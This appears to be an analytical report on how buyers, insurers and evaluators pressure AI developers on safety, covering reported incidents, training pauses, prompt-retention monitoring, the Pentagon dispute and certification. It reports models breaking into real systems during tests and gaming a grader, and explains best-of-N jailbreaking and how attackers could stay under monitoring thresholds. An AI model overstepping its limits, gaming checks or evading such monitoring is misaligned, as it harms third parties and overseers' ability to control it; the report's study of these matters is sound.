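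Even an honest disclosure leaves customers relying on the developer's explanation. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the model's alignment. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security and two problems with the models, which had reasoned their way past evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. A customer that read only the first account could have concluded that the models it was buying had no dangerous disposition and that better-isolated tests would solve the problem. However, Anthropic planned to give METR, the independent evaluator, access to all the transcripts, which would let someone outside the company check its interpretation.

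### Why the developers paused training

In August OpenAI and Anthropic each revealed that they had paused some training. If pressure from customers had caused these pauses, it would have affected model dispositions that customers can't test for.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to monitor more of its internal work, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. It said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks.

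Anthropic stopped its outside partners' cyber tests on unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as its safety rules were followed. Anthropic told Mills and Sabin it had used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test environments.

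Neither company mentioned customers as a reason for its measures. The measures also applied mainly to models that customers couldn't yet buy, and Anthropic's new rules for outside testers don't apply to customers that use safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5. A developer worried chiefly about losing customers would probably have started with the models they were already using. But companies don't always state all their reasons, and both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so either may have worried about its reputation with future customers.

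Anthropic took some costly precautions before any customer could have heard of the break-ins. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its grader. In April it froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. That spring it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing most new features. Customers pay for reliability and privacy, so their pressure may have contributed to the engineers' move. Customer pressure is less likely to explain the discarded training, since no customer had used that version of the model.

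Staff had a more visible influence than customers. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the pressure didn't come only from junior staff. OpenAI had also lost several leaders of its safety and ethics work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A developer that can't easily replace its researchers has good reason to listen to them, and researchers, unlike customers, can see how it trains its models.

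Governments and the public probably mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. Neither company said that a regulator had ordered it to stop. But Anthropic lists regulatory intervention among the possible consequences of a safety incident, and a developer might pause voluntarily in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. Ortutay describes growing worry about AI both inside and outside the industry. Dangerous cyber capabilities and escaped agents also gave the developers a direct reason to stop, since an agent that can break into Hugging Face might break into its developer's systems.

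Investors could encourage or discourage a pause. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, expects that shareholders would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company when it announced its pause. They might welcome fewer incidents, but they would also see a delayed model and a large monitoring bill.

Customers gave the developers a reason to keep the pauses short. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable competitor. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of setting a fixed length for a delay. That is harder when a rival may release its next model first. On 1 December, the Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported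 another delay, of at least six weeks. A customer that switches to another developer's better model during those weeks penalises Anthropic for the delay, even if the customer approves of the reason.

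## Two disputes in which customers opposed a developer's safeguards

Customers can weaken a safeguard without objecting to it, for example by leaving for a better model during a pause. In 2026, two disputes arose because customers objected directly to Anthropic's safeguards. Banks and other regulated firms opposed its decision to store their prompts to look for misuse, and the Pentagon opposed its limits on what the military could do with Claude. Both safeguards protected people outside the contract but placed some burden on the buyer.

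### Thirty days of prompts

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. From that day, Anthropic kept customers' prompts and the responses from both versions for 30 days.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the change affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). They could keep ZDR on older models but had to turn on storage wherever they wanted to use the new ones. Forrester noted that even companies that had negotiated their own ZDR agreements could not opt out. GitHub (2026), which offers several developers' models in its programming assistant, Copilot, told users that Fable 5 differed from its other Claude models in this respect. The change made no difference to consumers,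 because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Suppose each version has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting past the model's safeguards. An attacker who sends 500 of them has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that checks each request and then discards it will block nearly all of them, but leaves no record that they came from the same person, which would be obvious from a month of stored requests.

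An attacker can also split a plan into parts that look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

Anthropic let only a small group of approved reviewers read the stored text. They could open a conversation if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

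### Why buyers objected

Many enterprises accepted the safety argument but still couldn't use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* gives practical reasons. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive material. The bank in the earlier examples might have had to do all this before sending any loan files to Fable 5. Some firms also hold privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see, and those people don't include Anthropic's reviewers.

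Stored text can also leak, or a court can demand it. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its ZDR customers because it had never kept their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* uses this case to distinguish two promises a developer might make to a hospital or law firm: "we won't train on your data" and "we don't have your data".

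TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention rule. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* traces the report to The Verge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions. A rule meant to make the model safer therefore also prevented an independent evaluation, though of the model's abilities rather than its safety.

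Many other businesses reportedly declined to use Fable 5, but the number is unknown. Early refusals are even harder to count because a government order led to the model's withdrawal three days after the rule took effect.

The bank can easily miss a skipped round of tests, but it was certain to notice this rule because it had to turn on storage itself, so the detection probability, q, was 1. Customers can punish a developer most reliably for what they can see, including any safeguard that inconveniences them. The rule's benefit was much harder to see because it consisted largely of preventing attacks on other people.

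### What a rival could offer

Anthropic expected to lose business because of the rule. In its risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates to 14 August, Anthropic called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. It also warned of real risks to its success, "especially if competitors do not follow", in a passage quoted by Axios.

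The rule's cost to the developer depends heavily on whether competitors also store prompts. Suppose 100 banks like the one in the earlier examples dislike the rule, and each account's future is worth $38 million to the developer. If every leading developer stores prompts, perhaps ten of the banks will do without the best models, and the rule costs the developer $380 million. If one rival offers ZDR, all 100 may leave, and the cost rises to $3.8 billion. The rival faces the same choice, since storing prompts too would mean giving up the chance to win most of those banks. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each developer may therefore drop the rule even if both would prefer that everyone kept it.

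On 19 August OpenAI told business customers that they could keep ZDR on its most capable models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the data themselves.

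OpenAI's offer can't explain the whole reversal. Security chiefs from eight large financial firms had spent months helping to design Anthropic's system, so the work must have started before OpenAI's post. Competition may have affected the timing and perhaps also Anthropic's decision to give eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, before the new system was ready.

Anthropic said it made the changes in response to customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards". Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, concludes that enterprise customers are starting to influence how developers design their safety systems. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence that customers punished the break-ins earlier that summer. Customers objected to a specific rule, some restricted their use, and Anthropic changed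 the rule within 12 weeks and gave their objections as a reason.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a later version of the June page, still requires 30 days of storage for ZDR organisations unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible for an exception.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The new system opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Suppose the bank joins it and one of the bank's agents starts probing another company's network. The agent's prompts and outputs go into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys that the bank controls. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

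Automated systems then scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs that somebody has stolen the bank's login details, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains none of the prompts or outputs. The bank's security team collects the alert, reads the flagged transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

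If the bank buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the bank pays for the storage and has to find staff to handle the alerts.

Even if the bank holds the keys, the monitoring software has to decrypt a prompt to scan it, so the bank must still trust that the software passes on only what Anthropic has described. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its criteria for judging activity unsafe.

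The table compares the June rule with the two systems that followed it.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud storage | With the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider, though eligible customers could add their own | The customer | The customer |
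| Who can read flagged text | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| How the developer learns what happened | Its reviewers read the text | The customer reports back | It receives the type and severity of the activity |

Accounts differ on how long customers must keep the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* puts it at 30 days, as before, while The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers set their own retention policies. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic didn't disclose how long a window its systems scan.

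The length of the monitoring window affects how many requests an attacker can make without being detected. Suppose the software raises an alert after 100 similar requests in 30 days. An attacker who sends three a day will make only 90 in any 30-day period, and can send 500 in about five and a half months without triggering an alert. A shorter window would make this easier, although keeping its length secret makes it harder to plan.

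### When the customer is the culprit

The new arrangement probably works best against someone who has stolen the bank's login details. The bank, as the victim, wants to stop the thief. Its staff also know which employees work at night and which are assigned to test the bank's defences, so they can judge an alert better than someone at Anthropic could.

If the bank's agent breaks into another company's network, the bank will want to stop it but may not want to create a record that the other company's lawyers could use. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have read the transcript themselves and compared it with similar cases at other customers, but under the new system they depend on the bank's account. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic can't use the stored data to train its models or its misuse detectors. A developer therefore learns less from real use about how its model tends to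 behave.

The system is weakest when the customer itself is misusing the model. Suppose a company buys Claude to plan thefts from other firms' networks. The monitoring software sends an alert to the company's own security team, which ignores it or reports that nothing is wrong. The company could also use the alerts to learn which patterns the software detects, and change its methods until the alerts stop.

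Several safeguards remain against such a customer. Anthropic still screens individual requests, and Fable still blocks some dangerous ones. Under Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, organisations must apply and have their eligibility confirmed, so a newly registered front company may not get in. An established bank or hospital presumably poses little risk, though an eligibility check can't rule out a corrupt department inside a respectable firm. Anthropic could also automatically suspend an account after a serious alert, without anyone reading the text, but its announcement doesn't mention this.

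OpenAI chose a design that gives it more power over a dishonest customer. When its software flags something, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can take action against the account. A customer that wants to appeal can then share the text. The developer could meet buyers' demand for privacy and still keep its own alert, because a label such as "cyberattack, severe" discloses nothing from a client's loan file.

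However, a label is weak evidence, because a bank that pays people to attack its own network will produce much the same label as a criminal gang. OpenAI would have to ask the customer for an explanation, and the gang would have a false one prepared. Sending a label to the developer makes it harder for a dishonest customer to hide an alert, but it doesn't replace a reviewer who can read the transcript.

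### A weaker safeguard or one that more buyers accept

Critics of the change can point out that in mid-August Anthropic called monitoring across requests essential, then less than three weeks later gave eligible customers ZDR on the same models. The beta of the replacement didn't open for another 12 weeks, and until then Anthropic could check those customers' requests only one at a time. Any misuse it missed would be hard to find afterwards because it hadn't kept the records.

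The rule addressed a real risk. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's September threat report described an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen login details from one session to the next. The case shows why developers want to compare requests, but Pogorelec doesn't say whether the attackers used an account with ZDR, so it isn't evidence that the concession helped the attackers.

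Defenders of the new system can reply that a safeguard protects nobody if customers avoid it by going elsewhere. Whether the new system is safer for this reason depends on where those customers would have gone. Suppose 100 customers each face one serious misuse attempt a year. Under the June rule, 60 accept storage and the other 40 go elsewhere. Anthropic catches 90 per cent of the attempts among the 60 and misses six. Under the new system, all 100 use the model, but the monitoring catches only 75 per cent of the attempts and misses 25.

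If the 40 customers that refused the June rule had stayed with older, weaker models that couldn't do serious harm, the concession would have raised the number of missed attempts from six to 25. If they had moved to an equally capable rival that didn't compare requests, all 40 of their attempts would have gone unnoticed, and the concession would have reduced the number missed from 46 to 25. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of customers using a safeguard is a poor measure of its success, since a bank that never uses a dangerous model doesn't need monitoring on it.

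Both kinds of customer probably existed. Anthropic quotes buyers who said the new safeguards let them use AI in regulated work where they previously couldn't, which suggests that some had been doing without the strongest models. Others already bought from several developers and could have moved their work to OpenAI. That move is less dangerous than in the example because OpenAI also plans to monitor patterns, but in August it was still testing its system with early customers.

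Bargaining also added a reviewer who knows the business and has permission to read its files, which Anthropic's original rule lacked. This could well make detection more useful for stolen accounts and runaway agents. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, called the result "exactly what we asked for". The customers that Anthropic consulted included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. They had good reason to negotiate over who could see their clients' files, but little reason to insist that Anthropic keep an independent check on the customers themselves. The people a dishonest customer might attack had no part in the negotiations.

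### The Pentagon's demand

The regulated firms wanted to change how Anthropic monitored its models, whereas the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission to use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision.

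According to Nolan's account, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that treats a supplier as a threat to national security. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

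The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected officials and courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and that a supplier that can forbid lawful uses takes part of that decision away from them. An officer might also hesitate to rely on a system whose maker could object in the middle of an operation. But models may make dangerous practices possible before the law prohibits them. For example, a government that once needed thousands of analysts to read through citizens' messages could do it with software. An autonomous weapon could also misidentify a target and kill people who had no say in the contract.

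These limits left less room for compromise than the storage rule did. Anthropic could move prompts from its own servers to a bank's and keep much of the monitoring. But it had to either permit autonomous weapons or forbid them, though the two sides might have agreed on narrower definitions or required a person to approve each attack.

### A buyer with other suppliers

The dispute with Anthropic didn't leave the Pentagon without AI, because the department also had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Those contracts don't show what limits the three companies accepted.

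A buyer can easily avoid a restriction that only one supplier insists on, as long as another willing supplier's model is good enough for the job. Suppose the Pentagon wants a use that Anthropic forbids, and each of the other three developers, deciding independently, has a 70 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one agrees is then about 66 per cent. Even if each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees is still about 27 per cent.

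However, the developers' decisions affect one another. A developer that has watched a rival lose its government work may give in sooner. Developers could also draw confidence from one another and all refuse, as workers do in a strike. Without an understanding that the others will also refuse, each has to consider that the customer may just buy from another developer.

The contract, worth up to $200 million, was small for Anthropic, which took in that much in little more than a day at its third-quarter rate of sales. Its willingness to lose the contract is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a similar demand from its five largest customers. Anthropic changed its storage rule for customers that were worth far more to it, though their request was also easier to grant.

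Anthropic risked losing more than the contract because the government, unlike an ordinary customer, can also discourage others from buying. A supply-chain designation can affect military contractors that use a product in their government work. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court.

Suppose a developer would sacrifice up to $500 million in profit to keep a limit on how the military uses its model. If the Pentagon can only cancel a contract worth $100 million in profit, the developer will keep the limit. If a designation would also drive away contractors who bring in $900 million in profit, the developer would lose $1 billion in total, so it will drop the limit. So if the appeals court's ruling stands, other developers will have to consider that a government customer may do more than cancel an order when they refuse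 a request.

There is little sign so far that many private customers followed the government's lead. Anthropic's sales grew rapidly in the months after the president's order, though that growth could hide contractors that left or never signed up. A few customers may even have preferred a developer that had refused the Pentagon.

Anthropic's refusal kept its terms in place, but a developer would need to know how the buyer uses the model to enforce such terms. A military customer has strong reasons to keep its work secret, just as the bank has reasons to keep its clients' files private. If Anthropic permitted some military work but couldn't see it, it would have to rely largely on the Pentagon's own reports that the Pentagon was complying with a written ban on mass surveillance.

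## How buyers, insurers and evaluators could extend the pressure to safety

The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with far more than a cancelled order. A single bank could only cancel its $3 million account, and Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 would have made up for that loss in about 75 minutes. A hundred banks acting together would be harder to ignore, but they would first need a way to share what they know and to learn about dispositions that none of them can see.

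### Telling the other customers

If 100 banks like the one in the earlier examples each have a 1 per cent chance of noticing a lapse and act alone, the developer expects to lose one account, worth $38 million. If the banks share what they find and all leave when any one of them notices the lapse, the developer has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, chance of losing all 100 accounts. Its expected loss rises to about $2.4 billion, even though no bank is any better at detecting lapses.

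Economists call this community enforcement. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that the threat of punishment by others can keep people honest even when they keep changing partners. In one example, people know only what has happened to them. Anyone who meets a cheat stops cooperating with everybody, their later partners do the same, and the distrust spreads until it reaches the cheat. Most of the people this hurts did nothing wrong, just as a bank that lost faith in every developer because of one would punish the careful ones. Kandori also showed that if each person carries a visible label that changes with their conduct, a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members, provided they care enough about the future.

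Milgrom, North and Weingast's *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990) describes how such a label might have worked at the medieval Champagne fairs, where merchants often traded with strangers. In their model, a merchant could pay a private judge before a deal to check whether the other party had left an earlier judgment unpaid. If that party then cheated, the merchant could complain to the judge, who would award damages and record the cheat's name if they went unpaid. Only merchants who had checked the record before the deal could complain, so everyone had a reason to pay the judge's fee instead of relying on others to drive out cheats.

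A judge also protects honest sellers. If each of the 100 banks had a 0.1 per cent chance each quarter of wrongly blaming the developer, and all of them left after any accusation, a careful developer would have a 9.5 per cent chance each quarter of losing every account. The banks would need somebody to check accusations before acting on them.

But the judge at the fair could record only the cheating that merchants noticed. Banks will rarely notice when a model harms people they have no dealings with, so they would have to pay someone to look for such harm.

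### Paying for an evaluation

A thorough evaluation of a model might cost $5 million and be worth $200,000 to each of 100 buyers, because it would help them avoid agents that could damage their systems. Its total value would be $20 million, four times its cost, but no buyer will fund it alone, because that buyer would lose $4.8 million. If all 100 split the cost, each would pay $50,000 and gain a net $150,000, but each would gain more by letting the other 99 pay. This free-rider problem can leave all of them without the evaluation.

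Buyers could discourage free-riding with a conditional pledge, under which each pays $50,000 only if all 100 sign. A buyer that refuses would then get no evaluation, which gives it a reason to sign, but a single holdout could block the plan. If the pledge instead takes effect at 50 signatures, with each signer paying $100,000, the signers still gain $100,000 each, but the other 50 buyers can use the results without paying. The signers could keep the results to themselves, but then fewer customers would leave after a bad result and the developer would have less to fear.

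Even a fully funded evaluation would cover only what the buyers value, which probably wouldn't include tests that protect only strangers.

The table compares several ways of producing and using such evidence. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents.

| Proposal | What buyers could observe | What an outsider could verify | Who pays at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint requirements from banks or another sector | Which developers accept the same terms | Compliance with any term that is precise enough | Developers |
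| Incident-notice clause | Failures the developer finds, including those that harmed others | When the developer learned of a failure and when it told customers | Developers |
| Audit clause | Whether the developer ran the tests it promised | Test records and results | Usually customers |
| Evaluators with deep access | Some dispositions, including those of unreleased models | Which tests took place and their results | Developers, buyers, governments or donors |
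| AIUC-1 | How one agent performed in tests | That the agent met the standard at the time | The company that sells the agent |
| Insurance priced on audit results | The insurer's estimate of the risk, through the premium | Whether a covered loss occurred | The policyholder |

### Terms that buyers could demand together

When Anthropic began storing customers' prompts, it risked losing business to any rival that didn't. Buyers could remove that kind of disadvantage by jointly requiring a safeguard. If 100 banks refused to buy from any developer without it, every developer seeking their business would bear its cost, and none could win those accounts by dropping it.

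Banks can cooperate on such matters, as several did when they helped design Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but they will agree more easily on privacy than on harm to strangers. Competition law may also restrict rival banks from agreeing to boycott a supplier, so a published standard that each bank chooses to adopt would carry less legal risk.

Because there are only a few leading developers, the banks' threat also depends on at least one of them accepting the banks' terms. If the best model is worth $10 million a year to a bank and the second-best $9 million, switching costs the bank $1 million a year. If every developer refuses, a bank that carries out its threat loses $10 million a year, and the developers know this. Buyers are therefore most likely to succeed if they demand something that one strong developer already does.

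Customers could reasonably start by demanding notice of incidents. Anthropic's standard terms require notice only when a breach of its own security exposes personal data. A wider clause could cover any case in which a developer's model accessed someone else's systems without permission, including during tests and internal use. An arbitrator would need to establish only when the developer found out and when it told its customers.

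Such a clause could also make disclosing a break-in cheaper than hiding it. In the earlier example, disclosure cost the developer $50 million in lost business. Hiding the break-in had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and costing $200 million, or $10 million on average. If late notice also released customers from minimum spending worth $1 billion in profit, the average cost of hiding it would rise to $60 million, more than the cost of disclosure.

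A developer that never looked for incidents would have nothing to report, so the clause would also need to require a search. It might require the developer to run an automated check on the records of every high-risk test within a week, and an auditor could confirm from the logs that the check was run. The work looks manageable, since Anthropic identified its three break-ins within about a day of starting to look.

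Customers could likewise extend their audit rights, which now cover data protection, to an agreed set of safety tests. Separate audits would mostly repeat one another's work, so customers would do better to appoint one auditor and share the report.

### Evaluators with deep access

An evaluator with deep access could read a model's full reasoning, test the model with its safeguards off and examine records of how the developer's staff use it. Unlike a customer, the evaluator could also do this for models that the developer uses only internally.

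Developers rarely let outsiders check whether their software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. Exceptions include METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can also limit or withdraw it, so an evaluator may hesitate to publish damaging findings. Buyers could reduce this problem by making evaluator access a condition of purchase.

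Developers may object that an outsider with this much access would learn their trade secrets. Tomei and colleagues see audits as a compromise, since an auditor can inspect confidential material and publish only the conclusions. Deciding who should pay the evaluator is harder. An evaluator paid by the developer will want to be hired again, while buyers who pay for one themselves have to overcome the free-rider problem. A fund that collected fees from developers but chose the evaluators itself would avoid both problems, if buyers could persuade developers to contribute.

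### AIUC-1

The AIUC-1 certification, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, is fairly close to Kandori's visible label. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, with an annual audit and new technical tests every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the controls address, among other things, attempts to trick an agent, unauthorised tool use and cyber exploitation. The Alliance also lists certified companies in its public register, where any buyer can look them up.

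AIUC-1 assesses a model's conduct more directly than the older certificates do, because it involves testing the agent as well as reviewing the company's management. However, Zeltser points out that it doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify and with which tools. The seller can also meet some of the controls on safety and society, the two areas that matter most to outsiders, with paperwork alone.

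AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the accompanying insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified dangerous agents. This is a safeguard, but only against losses that their policies cover. The judge in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model is similarly tempted to take bribes, and stays honest only if future fees from merchants are worth more.

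Several companies obtained the certificate in 2026. In February ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced it was the first company to use insurance backed by AIUC-1. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) lists two sellers of financial software, Fieldguide in May and BlackLine in November. KPMG certified one of its own agents, which interviews the firm's staff to collect their expertise, and named Cursor, Lovable and the legal AI company Harvey among the other holders. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't eliminate risk.

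None of these companies is Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and most of them build agents on models that others trained. A law firm can learn a good deal about Harvey's agent from its certificate, but little about how the underlying model would respond to a hacker. Some pressure could still reach the model's developer, because Harvey would have a strong reason to complain or switch models if a new version of the model made its agent fail the quarterly tests.

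Buyers have also shown interest. The group of corporate security leaders that advises on the standard had more than 60 members when Schellman, the first accredited auditor, described it, and more than 250 by the time of KPMG's announcement. But advising on the standard is easier for buyers than turning away a useful product that doesn't meet it.

### Insurance priced on audits

An insurer can gather evidence from thousands of customers and use it to set premiums. Suppose the bank wants cover for $50 million of damage by an agent. If the insurer puts the chance of such a loss at 2 per cent a year, it expects to pay out $1 million a year. If audits show that another developer's agent is half as likely to cause the loss, the expected payout falls to $500,000. If the insurer passed on the difference, the bank would save $500,000 a year by choosing the safer agent. The bank would have this incentive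 before any accident happened, and it wouldn't need to understand the audit.

Insurers can also insist on precautions. Rune Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, told Fortune (2025) that insurers "can often enforce that you do take certain steps" to get certified. But insurance gives the bank less reason to monitor the agent, because the insurer will pay for most of the damage. A policy that made the bank pay the first $5 million of any loss would preserve some of its incentive to monitor.

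Soupel (2026) reports in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance* that commercial insurers increasingly consider how businesses use AI when they set premiums. This pricing rewards an accounting firm for its own precautions. It would put pressure on a developer only if the premium also depended on which model the firm chose.

Many insurers are instead preparing to exclude AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, offers three generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injury or damage to others. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) also describes a much broader exclusion, from the insurer Berkley, that applies to almost any use or development of AI in several kinds of professional and management liability policy.

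Insurers usually file new policy wording with state regulators. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, reports that seven insurers made more than 60 per cent of the filings for generative AI exclusions early in the year. About 40 per cent of these exclusions were for policies that pay only after a company's ordinary cover has run out. But an insurer may file an exclusion and never use it, and the Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

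Accounts of the insurance market differ. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company sells evidence that insurers can use to price AI risks, so she has an interest in the gap in cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording, and that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL offered cover for specific AI failures. Both accounts could be right, because many of the exclusions apply to general liability policies, not to cyber insurance. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes other policies that don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes between customers and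 insurers over claims.

A blanket exclusion does little to reward careful developers, because the bank bears its own losses whichever model it buys and gets no help in telling the models apart. An exclusion would be more useful if it restored cover for customers that disclosed their use of AI and let someone audit it. The analysts whom Big “I” cites expect insurers to introduce some exclusions of this kind.

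Insurers have little data on past claims, and they worry that one faulty model could cause losses at many companies at once. An insurer might hold 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the accidents are unrelated, it expects about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If they all come from the same fault in the same model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive a $10 billion loss.

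Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the insurance market, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Its insurance didn't fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could spread such losses more widely. Investors in these bonds earn interest in normal years and lose some or all of their money after a disaster. The bonds would make more money available for victims, but they would give the developer more reason to take care only if their price depended on how safe its models were.

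### Procurement standards and disclosure

Tomei and colleagues argue that buyers, insurers, auditors and investors lack comparable information about AI developers, and that standard disclosures would help all of them. A developer might report how much computing power it uses each quarter for safety work and for training, how it intends its models to behave, and what happened when testers attacked those models. People who aren't AI experts could then compare developers, and the developers with better results would win more contracts and raise money more cheaply.

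Poor information can also distort how much weight a buyer gives to risk. In the researchers' model, the risk aversion λ in the earlier formula changes with I, the amount the buyer doesn't know:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

Here λ₀ is the buyer's aversion to risk when it is fully informed, and s determines whether ignorance makes it more or less cautious. In the earlier example, λ was 0.5, and the bank valued the predictable model at $8.5 million and the riskier one at $8 million. If I is 2 and s is −0.5, λ falls to about 0.18. The bank then values the riskier model at $9.3 million and the predictable one at $9.1 million, so it makes the wrong choice. If s is +0.5, λ rises to about 1.36, and the bank values the riskier model at $4.6 million and the predictable one at $6.8 million. If its existing system were worth $7 million, it would buy neither. Better disclosure could therefore increase sales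 of safe models as well as reduce sales of risky ones.

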